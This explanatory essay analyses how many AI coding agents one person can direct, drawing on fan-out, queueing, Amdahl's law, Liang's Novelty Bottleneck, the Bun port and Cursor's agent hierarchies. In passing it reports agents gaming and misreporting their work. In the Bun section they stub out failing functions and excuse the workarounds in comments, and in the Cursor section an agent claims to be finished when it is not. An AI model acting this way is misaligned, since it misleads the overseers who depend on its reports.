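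Fan-out is a poor guide to how much good work each minute of the director's attention produces, which is what matters. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Speeding an agent up lowers its neglect time, so if a new model does the same stretch of work in 15 minutes instead of 30, fan-out falls from seven to four. The director still gets twelve finished stretches an hour, one for every five minutes of attention.

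Longer instructions can raise neglect time and still increase the operator's total effort. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and then runs alone for a long time, but writing the orders takes more effort than the operator saves. They also found that people who trusted a robot less stepped in sooner, which shortens neglect time even if the robot would have managed alone.

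### Waiting and remembering

The limit of seven agents holds only if each one stops exactly when the director is free. In practice, several may stop at once while the director is busy with another, and they have to wait. The table shows the effect of this waiting, using a standard queueing model originally for one mechanic looking after several machines. Each agent works for 30 minutes on average, and working and interaction times both vary randomly, following exponential distributions. The figures are illustrative, not measurements of agents.

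| Agents | At work, with 5 minutes' attention | Average wait | At work, with 10 minutes' attention | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 minutes | 2.0 | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3 minutes | 2.4 | 10 minutes |
| 7 | 4.9 | 8 minutes | 2.9 | 32 minutes |
| 10 | 5.7 | 17 minutes | 3.0 | 60 minutes |

If the seven agents never needed the director at the same time, six would be working while the director attended to the seventh. If they need the director at random times, on average fewer than five are working and each waits eight minutes for the director.

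The right-hand columns show what happens if the director needs another five minutes to recall what each agent was doing. Olsen and Goodrich divided interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning its next step and turning the plan into a command. They thought that understanding the situation probably did the most to limit fan-out, however capable the robot, and that it takes longer as the number of robots grows. Raising interaction time from 5 to 10 minutes cuts the formula's answer from seven agents to four. With the longer interaction time, going from four agents to ten adds little more than half a working agent, while the average wait rises from ten minutes to an hour.

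A waiting agent costs far less than a waiting employee because it uses no tokens until somebody replies, so the director may not mind a queue. But other agents keep changing the project in the meantime, and the waiting agent's work may no longer fit by the time the director replies. The director also has to remember every open session.

Software could choose which agent the director sees next, but a bad rule can make things worse. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a system that sends the operator to whichever robot is making the least progress. If one robot has a broken wheel, the system will keep sending the operator back to it, even though the best plan is to abandon it. False alarms also take up the director's attention, and Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticised the usual fan-out formula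 for ignoring them. If an agent asks permission for one harmless command per stretch of work, and the director spends two minutes on it, fan-out falls from seven to about five.

Agents could shorten the queue by asking fewer questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) begins with two coding agents that are both waiting for the same person. One is preparing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone determines when a day ends. Some questions like this need an answer from the person who delegated the task, while the agent can answer others from material it already has. In the paper's model, the person is available only occasionally and answers at most one question per period, so a question that an agent could have answered itself may delay one that only the person can answer. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on what the other agents need, which an agent in a separate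 session usually doesn't know.

Agents wait longest for their director on nights and weekends. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter article, estimates that four hours of managing yields about 40 hours of work from a person and 168 from an agent, assuming round-the-clock oversight. At four hours each, a 40-hour week covers ten subordinates of either kind. But an agent with a neglect time of 30 minutes stops working half an hour after its director goes to bed.

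### Garicano's hierarchy of knowledge

Economists reached almost the same formula by asking why firms have experts and junior workers. In Luis Garicano's model of 2000, workers handle the problems they can solve and take the rest to an expert. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version with two layers, in which

span = 1 / (cost of a question × share of problems workers cannot solve).

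An expert's span depends on how often workers need help and how long each question takes the expert, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. Suppose a problem takes a worker an hour, the worker needs help with one problem in five, and each question takes the expert ten minutes. The span is then 1 / (1/6 × 1/5), or 30 workers.

Fan-out gives nearly the same answer. The worker asks a question every five hours, so the neglect time is 300 minutes and the interaction time is 10, which gives (300 + 10) / 10 = 31. The results differ by one because fan-out assumes a robot is idle while its operator attends to it, whereas the worker in this model solves a problem an hour even when it needs help. In both formulas, span grows as workers handle more problems alone. If they needed help with one problem in ten instead of one in five, an expert could support about 60.

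Garicano's model adds that a firm can choose how much its workers know. More knowledgeable workers cost more but ask fewer questions. With the wages Xu and colleagues use in their charts, and 0.8 units of a manager's time per question, the best workers for the firm can solve 65 per cent of problems and the span is 3.6. Cutting the time per question to 0.5 narrows the span slightly, to 3.4, instead of widening it, because the firm now does better with cheaper workers who can solve only 41 per cent. A director faces a similar choice between a cheap model that needs a lot of help and an expensive one that needs less. Better tools for answering agents' questions may leave the director just as busy if they lead the director to use weaker agents.

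Xu and colleagues then add AI that makes mistakes and can work at the junior or expert level, either doing tasks itself or helping people do them. In all four cases, the span first narrows and then widens as the AI improves. For example, when AI takes over junior workers' routine tasks, the firm needs fewer junior workers to check its output than it needed to do the tasks, but the experts get as many questions as before, so there are fewer workers per expert. Later the firm hires workers who know more and rarely ask questions, and the span grows. This span counts only people, so it does not predict how many agents one person can direct.

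The blog post *How Many People Can One Manager Actually Manage?* gives much more definite numbers and refers to an unnamed new study of AI and span of control. It says AI might let a manager go from seven subordinates to 14 if their work is routine, but that in practice managers who tried to supervise 50 people were overwhelmed at 12. The study is probably Xu and colleagues' paper, in which the span changes nonlinearly, or possibly *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. Both papers present mathematical models and include no observations of managers, so the 12 and the 14 should not be treated as research findings.

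The second of these papers makes the limit on span easy to calculate. Suppose each subordinate takes 10 per cent of a manager's time, including two percentage points for important decisions that AI cannot speed up. The span is ten. If AI cuts the other eight points to one, the span rises to 33, and if it removes them altogether, the span reaches its maximum of 50. The paper concerns human subordinates, and its author, Alex Farach, says that assuming each AI agent takes up a manager's time in the same way would need a separate test.

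### Why task length is not neglect time

Researchers often describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. This is not the same as neglect time, which is how long the director can leave an agent alone. If a director treated an eight-hour task length as eight hours of neglect time, the formula would allow 97 agents at five minutes of attention per task.

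Suppose an agent takes 40 minutes to finish a task that would take a person eight hours, so its neglect time is at most 40 minutes. Checking the work may well take the director 20 minutes, which limits fan-out to three. If the agent succeeds only half the time, the director also spends half of those checks on work that has to be redone. Even so, the director spends only 40 minutes of attention for each successful task, far less than eight hours of skilled work. Progress on long tasks can therefore make directors far more productive without enabling them to direct many more agents.

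Olsen and Goodrich's robot halts at a rock, but an agent that has misread its instructions can keep producing plausible work until it has finished the wrong task. A 2026 column in The Irish Times, reprinted from the Financial Times, complains that agents fail silently where other software would crash or display an error message. In such cases, neglect time ends when the agent makes its mistake, though the director may not discover it until much later.

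### What people report

The same column quotes Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises companies on the future of work. He had heard people say that engineers should use ten agents at once, which he called a massive mental load. He has learnt to run no more than two or three.

Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor apparently writing in 2025, could barely manage four agents at once. They asked for clarification or permission at irregular intervals, and a task might take 30 seconds or 30 minutes. He lost track of which agent was doing what, a difficulty consistent with Olsen and Goodrich's work, and threw away half the agents' work because they had misunderstood him. Tunguz blamed his tools more than himself and expected an inbox for agents' work to help.

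He also reported that very productive engineers managed 10 to 15 agents. They wrote detailed specifications for that many tasks, sent them off, waited for the agents to finish and then reviewed the results. Working in batches removes most interruptions because the director decides when to look, but agents that finish early sit idle. These engineers also threw away half the work and restarted it with better instructions. Fifteen agents therefore delivered about as much accepted work as seven or eight reliable ones, but the engineer still wrote fifteen specifications and read fifteen results.

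These are a few people's accounts of their own habits, and they are hard to compare because a count of agents doesn't show how long each one runs or how much of its work is kept. The two lowest numbers are close to the table's figure for ten minutes of attention per half hour of work, but neither man reported these times, so the match may be a coincidence.

### The strain of overseeing AI

Fan-out treats attention as time and ignores fatigue. The best-known evidence on fatigue is a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, reported in the Harvard Business Review article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). BCG, the consulting firm that ran the study, says the workers were at large companies. The article defines AI brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental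 fog, headaches and slower decisions.

Among people who used AI, 14 per cent said they had experienced "brain fry" (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. The rate was 26 per cent in marketing and 18 per cent in software development, but about 9 per cent among managers and leaders, according to ITPro. Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). Bedard and colleagues found that using AI to replace routine tasks was associated with lower burnout scores but not with less mental fatigue. This fits the idea that oversight is the tiring part of working with AI.

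Respondents also felt more productive using up to three AI tools at once but less productive with a fourth, according to the radio station Fuego 102.9's summary of the study. The Work Forward puts the turning point slightly earlier, at three or more. The survey counted tools rather than agents, so neither figure is good evidence for Elliott's two or three agents. A programmer with ten sessions of one coding agent uses one tool, while someone who uses a chatbot, a transcription service and an image generator uses three and may direct no agents.

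The survey also asked people how they felt at only one point in time, and it did not measure how much work they finished. People who use four tools may already have more demanding jobs. The survey is reasonable evidence that overseeing AI tires people, but poor evidence for any particular limit. A director who uses the fan-out formula should at least measure interaction time late in the day as well as in the morning.

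### One engineer and 64 agents

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun seems to contradict all these small numbers. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Until 2026 its own code was mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of its crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how he moved 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work took 11 days in May, cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and added over a million lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

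Sumner used about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops in Claude Code that hand out tasks to agents. At most four ran at once, with 16 agents each, or 64 agents in all. While fixing compiler errors, the 64 agents worked in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote a fix, two reviewed it and one applied the reviewers' corrections. Sumner therefore had at most four workflows to attend to at a time, as many as Tunguz had agents, and he spent most of the 11 days monitoring them. He ran four because Bun's repository was too big to give each agent its own copy, not because four was all he could follow. He made four copies and had 16 agents share each one.

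The agents seldom needed to ask him what the program should do, because the old program already did it. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on either version, and they made more than a million checks. They served the same purpose as GCC had for Carlini's compiler. The job also came in pieces: 1,448 files to translate, then about 16,000 compiler errors to fix, then a list of failing tests. The translation took only about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the remaining time went on making the result compile and pass the tests.

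Sumner also focused on the workflows rather than on individual agents. Before the translation began, he talked with Claude for about three hours to produce a guide to turning Zig into Rust, then tried the process on three files. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a copy of the project began to use version-control commands that disrupted one another's work, so he changed the workflow to forbid them. Later, agents substituted empty functions for ones that would not compile, and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem was gone.

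One such correction applied to every agent in the workflow, and would have taken no longer with 640 agents than with 64. In Farach's model, the time each subordinate needs limits the span, but a fixed amount of time for the whole project does not. Most of Sumner's time was fixed in this way, whereas Tunguz had to answer each agent separately.

Sumner could not have checked all the code himself, because a million lines in 11 days is about 64 lines a minute, day and night. He read a lot of it beside the original, but mainly checked that the reviewing agents caught discrepancies and followed the guide. After the port had passed every test, users and developers found 19 regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust runs only during development, so the released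 program skipped it. A reviewer that compares the two texts could easily miss such a difference, especially if it is another copy of the model that wrote the translation.

Sumner is an interested party. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released. He writes of one engineer, but Anthropic credits "his team" on the page for an event where he was to speak. Still, the new Bun is in use. Willison (2026) found its version number inside his own copy of Claude Code.

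Few projects start with a finished program and a million checks. Someone has to decide what each part of a new product should do, and an agent that cannot find the answer in the project's files has to ask the director or guess. The director can prevent some of these questions by writing tests and examples first, as Carlini did, but that also takes time.

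## The part of the work the person cannot hand over

Sumner's old program already defined what the new one should do. On most projects, the director has to decide this during the work. The time spent deciding limits how much agents can speed up a project, even if coordinating them takes no time. Amdahl's law applies to the director's share of the work as well as to the agents' sequential work.

### A fivefold ceiling

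Suppose a job would take one person 100 hours, including 20 spent deciding what the program should do and judging the results. Agents can do the other 80 hours of work, each at the person's speed. Four agents finish their part in 20 hours, so the whole job takes 40 hours and is done two and a half times as fast. Sixteen agents bring it down to 25 hours, and 64 agents to just over 21. The person's 20 hours remain however many agents there are and however fast they work, so the speed-up never exceeds fivefold.

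The person may be able to decide about one part while agents build another. If the two kinds of work overlapped perfectly, four agents would be enough for a fivefold speed-up, and a fifth would add nothing. Only reducing the person's hours raises that limit. If agents took over half of the person's 20 hours, it would rise to tenfold.

Other people's time can also limit how fast a team delivers. The DeepLearning.AI article *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists* describes teams that can build software in a day and then wait a week for the legal department to review it. Even if agents built the software instantly, the total time would only fall from eight days to seven.

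The experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues do not show how large a director's share of the work usually is, because no person took part and the sequential part of the jobs came from dependencies between subtasks.

The fivefold limit also assumes a job of fixed size. Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl's law, covers jobs that grow with the number of workers. If the same 20 hours of decisions were enough for a job of 1,000 hours, agents could speed it up by up to fiftyfold. How much agents can do for one person therefore depends on whether the person's hours grow with the job.

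### Deciding what to build

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, used similar arithmetic to predict that no single development would make programming ten times as productive within a decade. McKinney borrows his distinction between essential difficulty, which lies in specifying, designing and testing a set of interlocking concepts, and accidental difficulty, which lies in expressing those concepts as a program and checking that it represents them faithfully. A tool that removed all the accidental work would bring a tenfold gain only if that work had taken nine tenths of the effort. Brooks believed that the essential work already took most of the time, though he gave no measurements.

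Brooks's rough rule for schedules gives coding a sixth of the time, so removing all of it would make a project only about 1.2 times as fast. Removing the testing too would make it about three times as fast, but he would not have counted all testing as accidental, since much of it finds mistakes in the specification.

The argument that agents remove only accidental difficulty starts from Brooks's observation that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." He thought clients could not specify a modern program exactly until they had tried some versions of it. McKinney, in *The Mythical Agent-Month*, doubts that even a flawless coding agent would change this. The software trainer Jason Gorman (2026), in *Specification Is A Conversation*, compares a typical specification to a film script with the line "A huge battle ensues". The producer can't estimate what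 the battle will cost because nobody has written it yet. An agent given such a specification has to ask for the missing details or make them up.

However, agents already do work that Brooks counted as essential. He quoted David Parnas's argument that people usually have to specify how to solve a problem, not just describe it. The exceptions were narrow, such as programs that generate sorting routines, and Brooks found it hard to imagine extending them to ordinary software. Coding agents now routinely choose the method themselves. They also make it much faster to build prototypes, which Brooks recommended so that clients could find out what they wanted. A director can now have agents build three versions and try them all the same day.

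So agents do reduce the essential work, though the client still has to choose among the three versions. Agents can't learn from their training or the project's files what this particular person wants, and a recent model of human effort places the limit on what the person can hand over at that point.

### The Novelty Bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a task as a series of E small decisions. A decision is novel if the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, and ν is the share of decisions that are novel. Novelty here has little to do with originality. The colour of a company's logo is novel until somebody tells the agent, while a clever sorting method from a textbook is not.

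The person spends effort on specifying the novel decisions, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. Liang makes each of these proportional to the number of decisions, so that

human effort = (ν + checking + correction + division) × E,

where the last three terms in the brackets are costs per decision. A task with twice as many decisions then takes twice as much of the person's effort. The model has five assumptions:

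- The decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a similar amount of instruction.
- Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share stays constant.
- Checking takes effort in proportion to the size of the output.
- The person knows what they want.
- The agent does not learn during the task.

Liang concedes that the straight-line growth comes from these assumptions and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The paper's simulations also produce a straight line, but that was almost inevitable because they add up independent decisions.

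The simulations are more useful for showing where the effort goes. Specifying one novel decision takes one unit of effort, and correcting an error takes two. The ordinary agent gets 95 per cent of routine decisions and 30 per cent of novel ones right. The better agent gets 99 per cent of routine decisions and 70 per cent of novel ones right, and catches four fifths of its own errors. The table gives the resulting effort per decision.

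| Agent and share of novel decisions | Specifying | Checking | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, 10% novel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary agent, 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary agent, 80% novel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| Better agent, 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

In the paper, a person without AI spends one unit of effort per decision. With the ordinary agent and mostly novel work, the person spends twice as much effort as they would alone. At 30 per cent novelty, the better agent cuts the person's effort by more than half compared with the ordinary one, but nearly all of the remaining effort is specification. Even with a perfect agent, the person would still spend 0.30 units per decision, which limits the gain to a little over threefold. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, in which the novel decisions are the part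 that cannot be delegated.

Better agents therefore reduce the effort per decision, but a job twice as large still takes twice the effort. Even so, Liang describes a tenfold reduction as enormous by any historical standard.

### Does effort have to grow with the task?

Liang also claims that the person's effort either grows in proportion to the task or, if the agent can do the whole task, stays fixed regardless of the task's size, with nothing in between. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. It fails if one decision settles many others, or if the agent learns as it goes. For example, if the chance that a decision is novel is 1 for the first, a half for the second, a third for the third, and so on, a task of 1,000 decisions has about 7.5 novel ones on average, and a task of 2,000 has only about 8.2.

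One decision can settle many others, as in Sumner's project, where his translation guide applied to every file. A rule in any project's notes can work similarly, although the model itself learns nothing. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on measuring the gain from agents, treats it as well established that people need to specify less when they share more context with their collaborator. Liang accepts that the novel share falls as agents' knowledge grows, and advises directors to reduce it with tests, style guides and conventions. In one of the simulations, the person's effort was 0.15 units per decision when the agent could infer 90 per cent of what the person wanted, and 0.06 when it could infer 99 per cent.

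Liang also argues that longer tasks need more checks because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. For at least an 80 per cent chance that each stretch of work is free of errors, the person has to check every 22 steps. By the same formula, they have to check every 4 steps at 95 per cent reliability, but only every 223 steps at 99.9 per cent. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts the checking to about a tenth, a much faster improvement than Liang suggests.

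The assumption that people know what they want is also doubtful, but dropping it tends to strengthen Liang's case. Suppose a person gives an agent $10,000 and a one-sentence request for an app that earns $100,000 a year. The person might refuse an app that is legally doubtful, or one that collapses after six months, and may not realise this until the agent proposes it. Brooks's clients who had to try a program before they could specify it were in the same position. Liang expects larger work to produce more of these discoveries, which is plausible, but the paper does not measure this.

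Even in the most favourable case, the person limits the total output. In the model from *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a capable enough AI needs only a fixed setup time from the person for each project. If setup takes ten minutes, one person can start at most 48 projects in an eight-hour day, however many agents are available. This resembles the limit on fan-out, except that the person never has to come back to a project.

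### Evidence from outside the model

Liang cites several studies that fit the model. The best designed is a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, sometimes with AI tools and sometimes without. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Liang attributes the slowdown to the tasks being highly novel to the AI, but the trial did not measure novelty. The size of the projects, which averaged over a million lines of code, might explain the result just as well.

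DORA, a Google research programme, surveyed about 39,000 professionals in 2024. Three quarters felt more productive with AI, but each 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent less software delivered and 7.2 per cent less stability. In data that the software company Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers, the developers wrote more code but their companies delivered no faster. We would expect this from Amdahl's law if writing code was not the bottleneck.

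These studies covered tools from 2024 and 2025, and newer tools are much better. METR tried to repeat its trial in 2026 and found the results unreliable, partly because developers refused to work without AI. Gorman describes a more recent Faros report on 22,000 developers. In that report, the time from finishing a change to releasing it rose by 480 per cent, and 31 per cent more changes reached users without any review. This suggests that human review has become the bottleneck and that some teams skip it. However, Faros did not assign teams to use AI at random, and Gorman sells training in the practices he thinks would solve the problem.

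None of this tests Liang's central claim. A test would time the same people using the same agent on jobs of different sizes, and Liang cites no such study. Liang does offer the paper itself as an example. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to formalise the model, write the simulations and draft the text, and Liang reports that the human effort still grew in proportion to the paper's complexity.

### Several people, each with agents

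If one person's decisions limit the work, a company could add a second person with agents of their own. Liang extends the model to n people who share a task, and gives the time they take as

time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n.

Here c is the human effort each decision needs, which falls as agents improve. β is the time each additional person adds to the schedule because people have to keep their intentions consistent. τ is the factor by which agents multiply each person's output, and γ is the work of fitting that output together with everyone else's.

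Liang sets β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1. Without AI, there is no γ term, and each extra person adds 0.5 units of coordination time. If agents multiply everyone's output by ten, each extra person adds 0.5 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.5 units. Agents therefore make large teams less efficient, which Liang calls "the AI-era Brooks's Law". The table gives results for a task of 5,000 decisions. Liang calculated the fastest team and its time, and the last two columns come from the same formula.

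| Agents multiply output by | Human work to share | Coordination per extra person | Fastest team | Its time | Time for 6 people | Time for 26 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 836 | 205 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 | 421 | 114 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 | 173 | 64 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 | 92 | 58 |

Agents that multiply output by ten cut the shortest possible schedule by less than half. They cut labour far more, from 10,000 units (100 people working for 100 units of time) to about 1,000 (18 people working for 55). A company that already uses its fastest team would therefore mainly save money.

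Agents make the best team size smaller mainly because they leave much less human work to divide. Without AI, adding an eleventh person to a team of ten saves 45 units of time. With the strongest agents, it saves only 3, and extra coordination accounts for just one unit of that difference. If coordination had stayed at 0.5 per person, the best team size would still have fallen from 100 to 32. The extra coordination reduces it further, to 18.

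The extra coordination is also the more doubtful part of the argument. On a job of fixed size, faster agents produce the same program sooner, so people have no more output to fit together in total. Coordination should rise only if agents write more code for the same job, as they did in McKinney's experience. If it stayed at 0.6 per person, the best team would have 29 people, far fewer than 100. Liang's prediction of smaller teams is therefore better supported than the claim that agents make coordination worse.

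### Six people and twenty-six

In a post with the same title as McKinney's essay, Gorman responds to an unattributed claim that six developers with AI can do the work of 26. He would expect six to beat 26 "with or without AI" because of the lines of communication in a large team. He calls this Brooks's law, but his point is about team size, not about adding people to a late project.

Liang's figures support the original claim, since six people with the strongest agents need 92 units of time and 26 people without AI need 205. Gorman's stronger version is wrong for this task, because the 26 finish first whenever both teams have the same tools. Six people finish first only on smaller jobs, with fewer than 78 decisions if neither team has AI and fewer than 2,340 if both have the strongest agents. QSM's records of human projects are also evidence against his version, since the large teams were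 not notably slower than average.

Liang derived the results from chosen values and did not measure β or γ. Gorman observed in his workshops that a team of four has a big advantage over a team of twelve in completing the exercise. He publishes no counts, and the exercises are short jobs, on which the formula also favours small teams.

Gorman says he has not tested his view of agents. He suspects that the number of agents that can usefully change the same code at once may be as low as one, unless their parts are very well separated. The people he has watched longest have settled on having agents take turns. He argues that agents have to merge their changes one at a time to be safe. If each merge and its tests take ten minutes, a project can accept at most 144 changes a day, however many agents write them. A team can raise that limit by speeding up the tests or merging several changes together.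 Carlini's 16 agents and Sumner's 64 show that many agents can work on one program when somebody has separated their tasks, which is the exception Gorman allows.

Some companies are already trying much smaller teams. LeadDev's *AI has us asking, does (team) size still matter?* (2026) describes "swarms", often one developer and one product manager, who make the decisions and leave much of the rest to agents. *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists* gives a reason for small teams that Liang's formula leaves out. The formula treats people as interchangeable, but a traditional project needs engineers, designers, marketers and lawyers, and each group waits for the others. One person using agents to do several of these jobs removes some of the waiting, though even a team of two still has to wait if only the legal department can approve the release.

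## Agents that manage other agents

A director with no time to manage more agents can put some agents in charge of others. Companies have long done the same with people. When a manager has as many subordinates as one person can handle, the company puts supervisors between the manager and the workers, and it adds another layer when the supervisors have too many subordinates. Each layer has drawbacks, though, and some people now think that agents can organise themselves without a person designing the layers.

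### The arithmetic of layers

If nobody may have more than five direct subordinates, a director can have five managers, each with five managers below them, who each have five workers. That makes 30 managers and 125 workers. On Graicunas's larger count, nobody has more than 100 relationships to watch, while a single superior over all 125 workers would have a 40-digit number of them.

An instruction from the director changes hands three times before it reaches a worker. If each step passes on 95 per cent of what the director intended, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, arrives. A wider span saves both managers and steps:

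| Workers | Largest span | Managers | Steps to a worker | Intention that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 5 | 30 | 3 | 86% |
| 125 | 12 | 11 | 2 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2,500 | 6 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,110 | 4 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 90% |

The span of five and the 95 per cent are both illustrations. Nobody has measured how much of an intention survives each layer of management, and the loss must depend on the instruction, since "make it faster" is easier to misread than a list of tests to pass. Software can reduce the loss by attaching the director's original request to every agent's instructions, which uses some extra tokens. But a worker also needs to know what the managers above it have decided, and the original request doesn't include those decisions.

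Reports lose detail on the way up as well. If every manager condenses five reports into one of the same length, the director of 125 workers reads five reports, or 4 per cent as much text as the workers wrote.

Developers of agent software still recommend the old remedy of adding a layer of supervisors. Tambe, Gao and colleagues, in slides on organising agents, quote advice from LangGraph, a toolkit for building them. When a growing number of agents overwhelms one supervisor, the advice is to create specialised teams, each with its own supervisor, and to put another supervisor in charge of them all. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate* (2025) argues more generally that theories of human organisation can help people design groups of agents and control their quality.

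### Equal agents and planners at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried several ways of organising agents while building a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Cursor, January 2026) describes a first design in which all the agents had equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

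Cursor then removed the lock and made an agent's change fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents made small, safe changes and none took on the difficult parts. Carlini's agents also worked as equals, but they avoided this problem as long as they had hundreds of failing tests to use as a list of tasks. Cursor's agents had to find the tasks themselves. A flat group may therefore work well once somebody else has divided the job.

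Lin's fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that followed. In the first, one agent wrote a complete plan, a second used workers to carry it out, and a third judged whether to run another round. The slowest worker held up every round, and the plan could not change in response to what the workers discovered.

Cursor next gave most of these jobs to a single agent, which planned, started workers, reviewed and merged their code, and decided when the work was finished. The agent would stop at random, do the work itself, start only a few narrow tasks, or say it had finished when it hadn't. Lin concluded that it had too many roles at once. Graicunas worried about the same overload in human managers.

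The final design is a tree. A root planner takes the whole request and issues tasks but writes no code, so it is an orchestrator, not a surgeon in Brooks's sense. When a planner can divide its part of the project, it starts subplanners, which can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the program and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it writes one report, including its concerns and any departures from the plan, and the system sends the report to the planner that issued the task.

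The agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code, peaking at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin says nobody had to intervene once the system started. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

Cursor also removed an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts across the whole project. With hundreds of workers, this agent had become a bottleneck, and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor had required every commit to be free of errors, but one small error stopped the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor did better by accepting a low, steady rate of errors, in effect trading more mistakes for less intercommunication. Lin suggests that an agent could clean up the errors before a release.

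This is one company's account of a product it sells, and the effect of the organisation is hard to separate from that of the other changes. Cursor also replaced the model, moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, and rewrote the prompts, which Lin thinks mattered more than the model or the surrounding software. He reports that token output grew in proportion to the number of agents, but this doesn't show that the number of working features grew at the same rate. Still, twenty equal agents did the work of three, and hundreds later worked at once, so the organisation probably made a difference. Lin thinks the right amount of structure is somewhere in the middle.

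The instructions caused more trouble than the layers did. Lin reports that a vague instruction to implement the web specifications led agents deep into obscure, rarely used features. The agents also neglected speed until the instructions included it as a requirement. The first version's architecture could not grow into a full browser. The table above counts what managers lose when the director has expressed a clear intention. Here the director had left things out, and hundreds of agents built on the omissions. Such gaps were easy to fix once somebody noticed them, since one list of forbidden libraries corrected every agent in a later run.

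### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result from a much larger group. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, asks whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), agents running an unreleased model proved that it can. People gave the agents these directions:

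- They chose the problems, which were all the open Millennium problems and some others, a few of them easier.
- They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to show that the motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
- Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. People then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
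- They switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group for the others.

The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step.

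The agents sent more than eight messages a second. A person reading one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need over ten months to read them all. Yet the agents communicated little by Brooks's standard. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one agent, at most 5 or 6 per cent of the pairs exchanged one. OpenAI does not say how many agents received each message, and one message to a whole group would connect many more pairs. The agents also wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so unless the messages were very long, most of the text was work on the problem.

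Nobody tried the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents, so the run does not show that 10,000 were necessary. Repeated attempts also help most when the answer can be checked, as a proof can. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that the tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost a customer about $22 million. OpenAI's own cost would be much lower, but the company has not published a figure.

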